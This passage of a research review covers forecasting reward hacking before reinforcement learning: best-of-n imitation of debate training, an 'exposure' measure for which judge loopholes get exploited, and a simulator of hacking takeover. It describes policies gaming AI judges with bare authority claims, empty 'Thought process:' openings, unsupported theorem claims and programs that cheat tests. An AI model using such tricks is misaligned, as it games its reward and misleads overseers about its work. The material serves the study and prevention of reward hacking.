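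Reweighting lets the developer forecast further ahead. The developer draws many answers once, then calculates what a more heavily optimised model would return, either with best-of-n or by multiplying each answer's share by exp(score/β). But reweighting can't produce an answer that isn't in the pool. A pool of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of missing the earlier one-in-10,000 exploit, which would make the forecast falsely reassuring. If the exploit does appear, its estimated frequency is at least ten times too high, so the forecast is too alarming.

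Optimising a prompt can elicit behaviour that sampling would miss, because one added instruction can make a rare behaviour common. A person can also read the changes to the prompt. Wahi describes an incident in which corrupted labels led a prompt optimiser to delete correct compliance rules. A reviewer could spot the deletion by comparing the two versions. Feedback within a conversation can have similar effects. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on code generation, gave models incorrect test cases as feedback and found considerable reward hacking, although the weights never changed.

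The weakness of this approach is that models learn differently from a prompt than from weight updates. When Wells and colleagues tried it, their debaters reasoned about how to persuade the judge, but this seemed unlike the behaviour that reinforcement learning would produce. An exploit discovered through a prompt proves that the scorer has a fault, but not that training will lead a model to the same exploit.

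### Behaviour the starting model almost never shows

Strictly speaking, a language model gives nearly every possible text some probability, so training rarely creates behaviour from nothing. Wahi points out that the important question is whether anyone could find the behaviour with a practical number of samples.

Whether a pool of samples can imitate a training run seems to depend heavily on the task. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, cites work in which reinforcement learning mostly reweighted what the starting model could already do and rarely solved problems that it missed on every try, but also cites evidence that longer training can solve new problems. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model to write code that draws pictures, and estimated that an early checkpoint would need between a million and 100 million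 samples per task to match later ones. Earlier work on maths estimated 100 to 1,000. The larger estimates extend fitted lines well beyond the data, but even if they are ten times too high, no pool of practical size would have imitated that training run.

EleutherAI, a research group, tried to estimate the frequency of rare exploits without waiting for them to appear. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of a model on programs that cheat their tests, leaving out any reasoning. They then had this copy write reasoning, and gave the opening words to the original model to continue. Because these openings are much more common in the copy's output, each exploit has to count for less:

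weight = original model's probability of the opening ÷ copy's probability of it.

Averaging these weights over all attempts, with failed exploits counting as zero, should give the true rate. In practice, the estimate was far too low. At the first checkpoint, the model exploited the tests about three times in 10,000 attempts, but the estimate was three in a billion. Most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning that happened to end in a cheating program, so openings about cheating didn't reflect how exploits usually arose.

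The trend in the estimates was more useful. From the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated six cases in which an exploit later became common from ten in which it didn't. That test was easy, though, because eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had not been trained on exploits. The experiment also used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

### Imitating debate training with best-of-n

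Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, built the most detailed stand-in for a training run in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-n Optimization* (2026). The group used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange with a single "yes" or "no", and the probability it gave to "yes" was the score.

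These scores form a tree. The researchers can then calculate the effect of optimising each player without sampling anything more. If best-of-n draws n answers from a pool of N, with replacement, the chance that it returns the answer ranked k, counting up from the worst, is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k−1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that none of the draws ranks above k. The second removes the cases in which all of them rank below k. For the critic, the ranking is reversed, because a lower judge score for the solution counts as better.

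The calculation starts with the innermost player. Suppose there are three solutions, of which only A is right, and the judge alone scores them 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4. Each then gets three critiques, which lead to these scores:

- A: 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6
- B: 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1
- C: 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2

An unoptimised critic gives each solution the average of its three scores. A best-of-2 critic gives it a weighted average, with weights of 5/9 on the lowest score, 3/9 on the middle score and 1/9 on the highest. The proposer then uses best-of-2 to select among the solutions.

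| | A (right) | B (wrong) | C (wrong) | Chance of returning A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 33% |
| Unoptimised critic | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 56% |
| Best-of-2 critic | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 56% |

Adding a critic improves best-of-n because it moves A above B. Optimising the critic doesn't change the best-of-n result, because A already ranked first and best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. A policy gradient also depends on their size. With the unoptimised critic, B scores 0.07 above the average of the three, so training would reinforce it along with A. With the optimised critic, B scores 0.02 below the average, so training would make it slightly less likely.

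### What the imitation found

The main experiments used 28 questions on programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs. Sonnet had solved each one in 5% to 60% of its attempts, which left room for improvement.

On the programming questions, optimising the proposer against the judge alone raised its win rate but lowered its accuracy, as in the over-optimisation curves for reward models. On the puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on programming and proofs. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs, where letting the proposer think for longer worked better than debate.

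Optimising the critic or the rebuttal made almost no difference on average. A follow-up analysis by the same project helps explain this. Extra critiques improved results mostly because averaging over them made each solution's score less noisy. Picking the most damaging critique added very little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten programming questions, where a stronger critic could work out an input that broke the program. In an example from Arcadia Alignment, the program calculates the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right after a weak critique and almost none after a strong one. The strong critic said that a star with two arms of length one needs 4 steps, while the program's formula gives 6.

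The program is wrong, as the critique claims, but the critique miscalculates its counterexample. The network is three points in a row, and the walk starts in the middle. It reaches one end in one step. From there, each two-step trip has an even chance of ending at the other end, so the walk needs four more steps on average and the correct answer is 5. Best-of-n selected this critique because it lowered the judge's score the most, and a miscalculated counterexample did that as well as a correct one would have. A critic trained on the same reward could learn to include numbers without learning to calculate them correctly.

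With rebuttals included, this kind of imitation took about 52,500 calls to the debating model per question, which cost around $500, plus $3 for the judge. By comparison, Wells and colleagues estimate that 100 steps of debate training with a much smaller model cost about $250. But best-of-n works on a model whose weights the researchers can't train, and they can use one tree to answer many questions about the protocol.

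### Prompted critics and trained critics

In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and only a critic trained alongside the solver helped. In the best-of-n experiments, a prompted critic provided nearly all the benefit. The two projects differ too much to say that their results contradict each other.

| | Best-of-n imitation | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
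| Task | Programming, puzzles and proofs | Competition maths |
| Judge | One word, no reasoning | Reasons before each of eight votes |
| Critic | No private reasoning, may not concede | Reasons privately, at most 50 to 150 words |
| Unoptimised critic | Averaged over 50 critiques per solution | Frozen model, tried in preliminary runs |
| Optimisation | At most best-of-20, one question at a time | Many updates across a large set of questions |

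Optimising the critic added almost nothing on the programming questions, even when Arcadia Alignment let the judge reason and sampled it eight times. The judge's limited reasoning is therefore probably not the main reason for the small gain.

Optimisation pressure looks like a better explanation. Best-of-20 has a KL divergence of at most about 2.05, and best-of-10 returns the top answer in a pool of 50 only 18% of the time. A prompted critic may be good enough at that level of pressure and fail later, once the solver has learned which mistakes the critic misses. Some of the accuracy curves with a critic were starting to bend down at the highest settings, which fits this account. The imitation also treats each question separately, so it can't show a solver learning a trick on one question and using it on all the others. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, tricks of that kind caused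 most of the damage.

### Is success with best-of-n necessary?

Arcadia Alignment claims that a positive result with best-of-n is "necessary but not sufficient" for reinforcement learning to work. It is not sufficient, because Fang and colleagues' majority-label reward model and Cheng and colleagues' summed step scores both worked well for selection but failed in training.

It is more doubtful whether a signal must help at test time to be useful in training. In a study by He and colleagues, training a model on votes that were nearly always wrong improved its results on other tests, though those votes would have looked useless at test time. Choudhury's process reward model helped much more in training than in selection, where its gain was so small that a developer could easily have taken it for noise. A developer who treated the best-of-n result for critics as a requirement would have dropped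 co-training, the only version of debate that worked for Kenton and colleagues.

Falling accuracy as n grows is still a serious warning, because early updates also favour high-scoring answers. A flat result is much weaker evidence against a method, because selection can't show improvements that carry over from one question to another and ignores changes in the gaps between scores.

### Which loopholes training finds

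Judges have many weaknesses, and a developer who can't fix them all would like to know which ones matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted this before training from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per update × how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the judge accepts it.

One measure for testing a training signal before training is the number of times per update that the starting policy would earn a reward with a pattern that fools the AI judge. One study examined 14 such patterns, including a lone "{" and the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. The policy was a small Qwen model, trained on maths problems for 300 updates with the judge's verdict as its only reward.

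In one run, the policy claimed authority in 2.1% of its answers (for example, by saying that its "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the result), and the judge accepted such claims on 61% of problems. Multiplying these rates by the 256 answers per update gives an exposure of 3.3. In another pattern, the policy said that theorems proved its answer but didn't work anything out. This fooled the judge 90% of the time but appeared in only 0.6% of answers, for an exposure of 1.35. The claims of authority took over first, at update 60, within the range of 44 to 153 in the prediction recorded before training.

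The next table shows how often each measure correctly named the first pattern that a policy exploited.

| | Exposure | Judge's acceptance rate alone | Policy's frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 main runs with exploitation | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 runs with one pattern blocked | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 runs with two planted patterns | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The comparison in the last row favours exposure because the researchers chose pairs of patterns for which one of the other measures would give the wrong answer. Even so, six correct predictions out of six are good evidence for the product.

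A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. One judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers averaged 97.9%, and policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Another judge averaged 93.3%, but only one of three policies exploited it.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems. Early in training, the judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to these problems, compared with about two thirds on easy ones. A successful trick's reward was therefore further above its group's average on hard problems, and GRPO reinforced it about 2.6 times as strongly. This also explains the one failed prediction. The pattern with the highest exposure in that run fooled the judge on 30% of problems, but the judge accepted 26% of the policy's answers anyway, so the trick received hardly more reward than an ordinary attempt.

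Exposure predicts only the first takeover. In six runs, a second trick became established later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most answers use the first trick, the average reward is high, so only a trick that the judge accepts even more often can spread.

The study's main limitation is that the researchers had to plant the patterns. Only 19 of the untouched model's 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 patterns, so Lyu and colleagues added examples to a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. In runs without planted examples, no pattern took over within 300 updates. The method can rank loopholes that a policy already uses in about 1% of its answers, but it is little help in predicting which much rarer ones would emerge in a longer run.

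### Forecasting from small training runs

A starting rate also can't predict when hacking will take over if the training settings differ. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems with known loopholes. A model that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point where half its answers were hacks. This doesn't conflict with Lyu and colleagues' result, which compares patterns within the same run.

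Deng and colleagues therefore drop the restriction to a fixed model and learn from small training runs. Their simulator tracks the chance of a correct answer, a hack or anything else on each problem. It learns from real runs how results on one problem change these chances on every problem. The simulator was fitted on ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and it predicted when hacking would take over in a model with four billion with a median error of 11.3%. Its ranking of eight new training set-ups had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ranking. Using five real runs of each set-up to predict five others gave a median error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, so runs of the same set-up vary a good deal.

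The simulator also showed that ordering problems from easy to hard made hacking worse, and it helped the researchers find orders that nearly doubled the time before hacking took over. But it needs a detector for the hacks, and its small runs have to use the same set of problems. The simulator would not help with a loophole that nobody has noticed.

### Four checks before a full run

These studies support a short procedure, starting with the cheapest checks.

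1. Collect gold labels for a few hundred questions, draw a large pool of answers to each, and plot the gold score against the proxy score as n grows. *APLOT* (2025), which proposes a method for training reward models, uses a similar test up to a KL divergence of 5, or n of about 400, and expects both scores to keep rising. Agreement at the top of the ranking matters most, because a larger n selects from there. *Whether or Where?* studies this match between proxy rank and true quality within a fixed pool.

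2. Score deliberately bad answers, such as an empty one, a lone symbol, a bare claim to be correct, and a good solution padded with empty steps. Any that score above the policy's average answer would earn a positive push in training. Include hard questions, where that average is lowest.

3. Score 16 or so of the policy's own answers to each training question and look at the spread. If all the answers to a question get the same score, they teach the policy nothing. If the scores differ only slightly, check some against the gold labels before using an algorithm that magnifies small gaps.

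4. Run a short pilot with the real policy, scorer and algorithm, and track accuracy on questions with gold labels that the training never uses. A gold score that falls while the proxy rises is the sign to stop.

The pilot has to run long enough for the failure to appear. Some policies learned to exploit process reward models within 50 updates, but collapses from majority voting took several hundred, so a pilot of 100 updates would have caught the exploitation and missed the collapses. The holdout also has to be reasonably large. With 174 problems, about as many as Shafayat and colleagues held out, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of almost four points, so a small decline would be hard to distinguish from noise. Continuing to test on the holdout during the full run adds little overhead and can catch failures that appear after the pilot ends.
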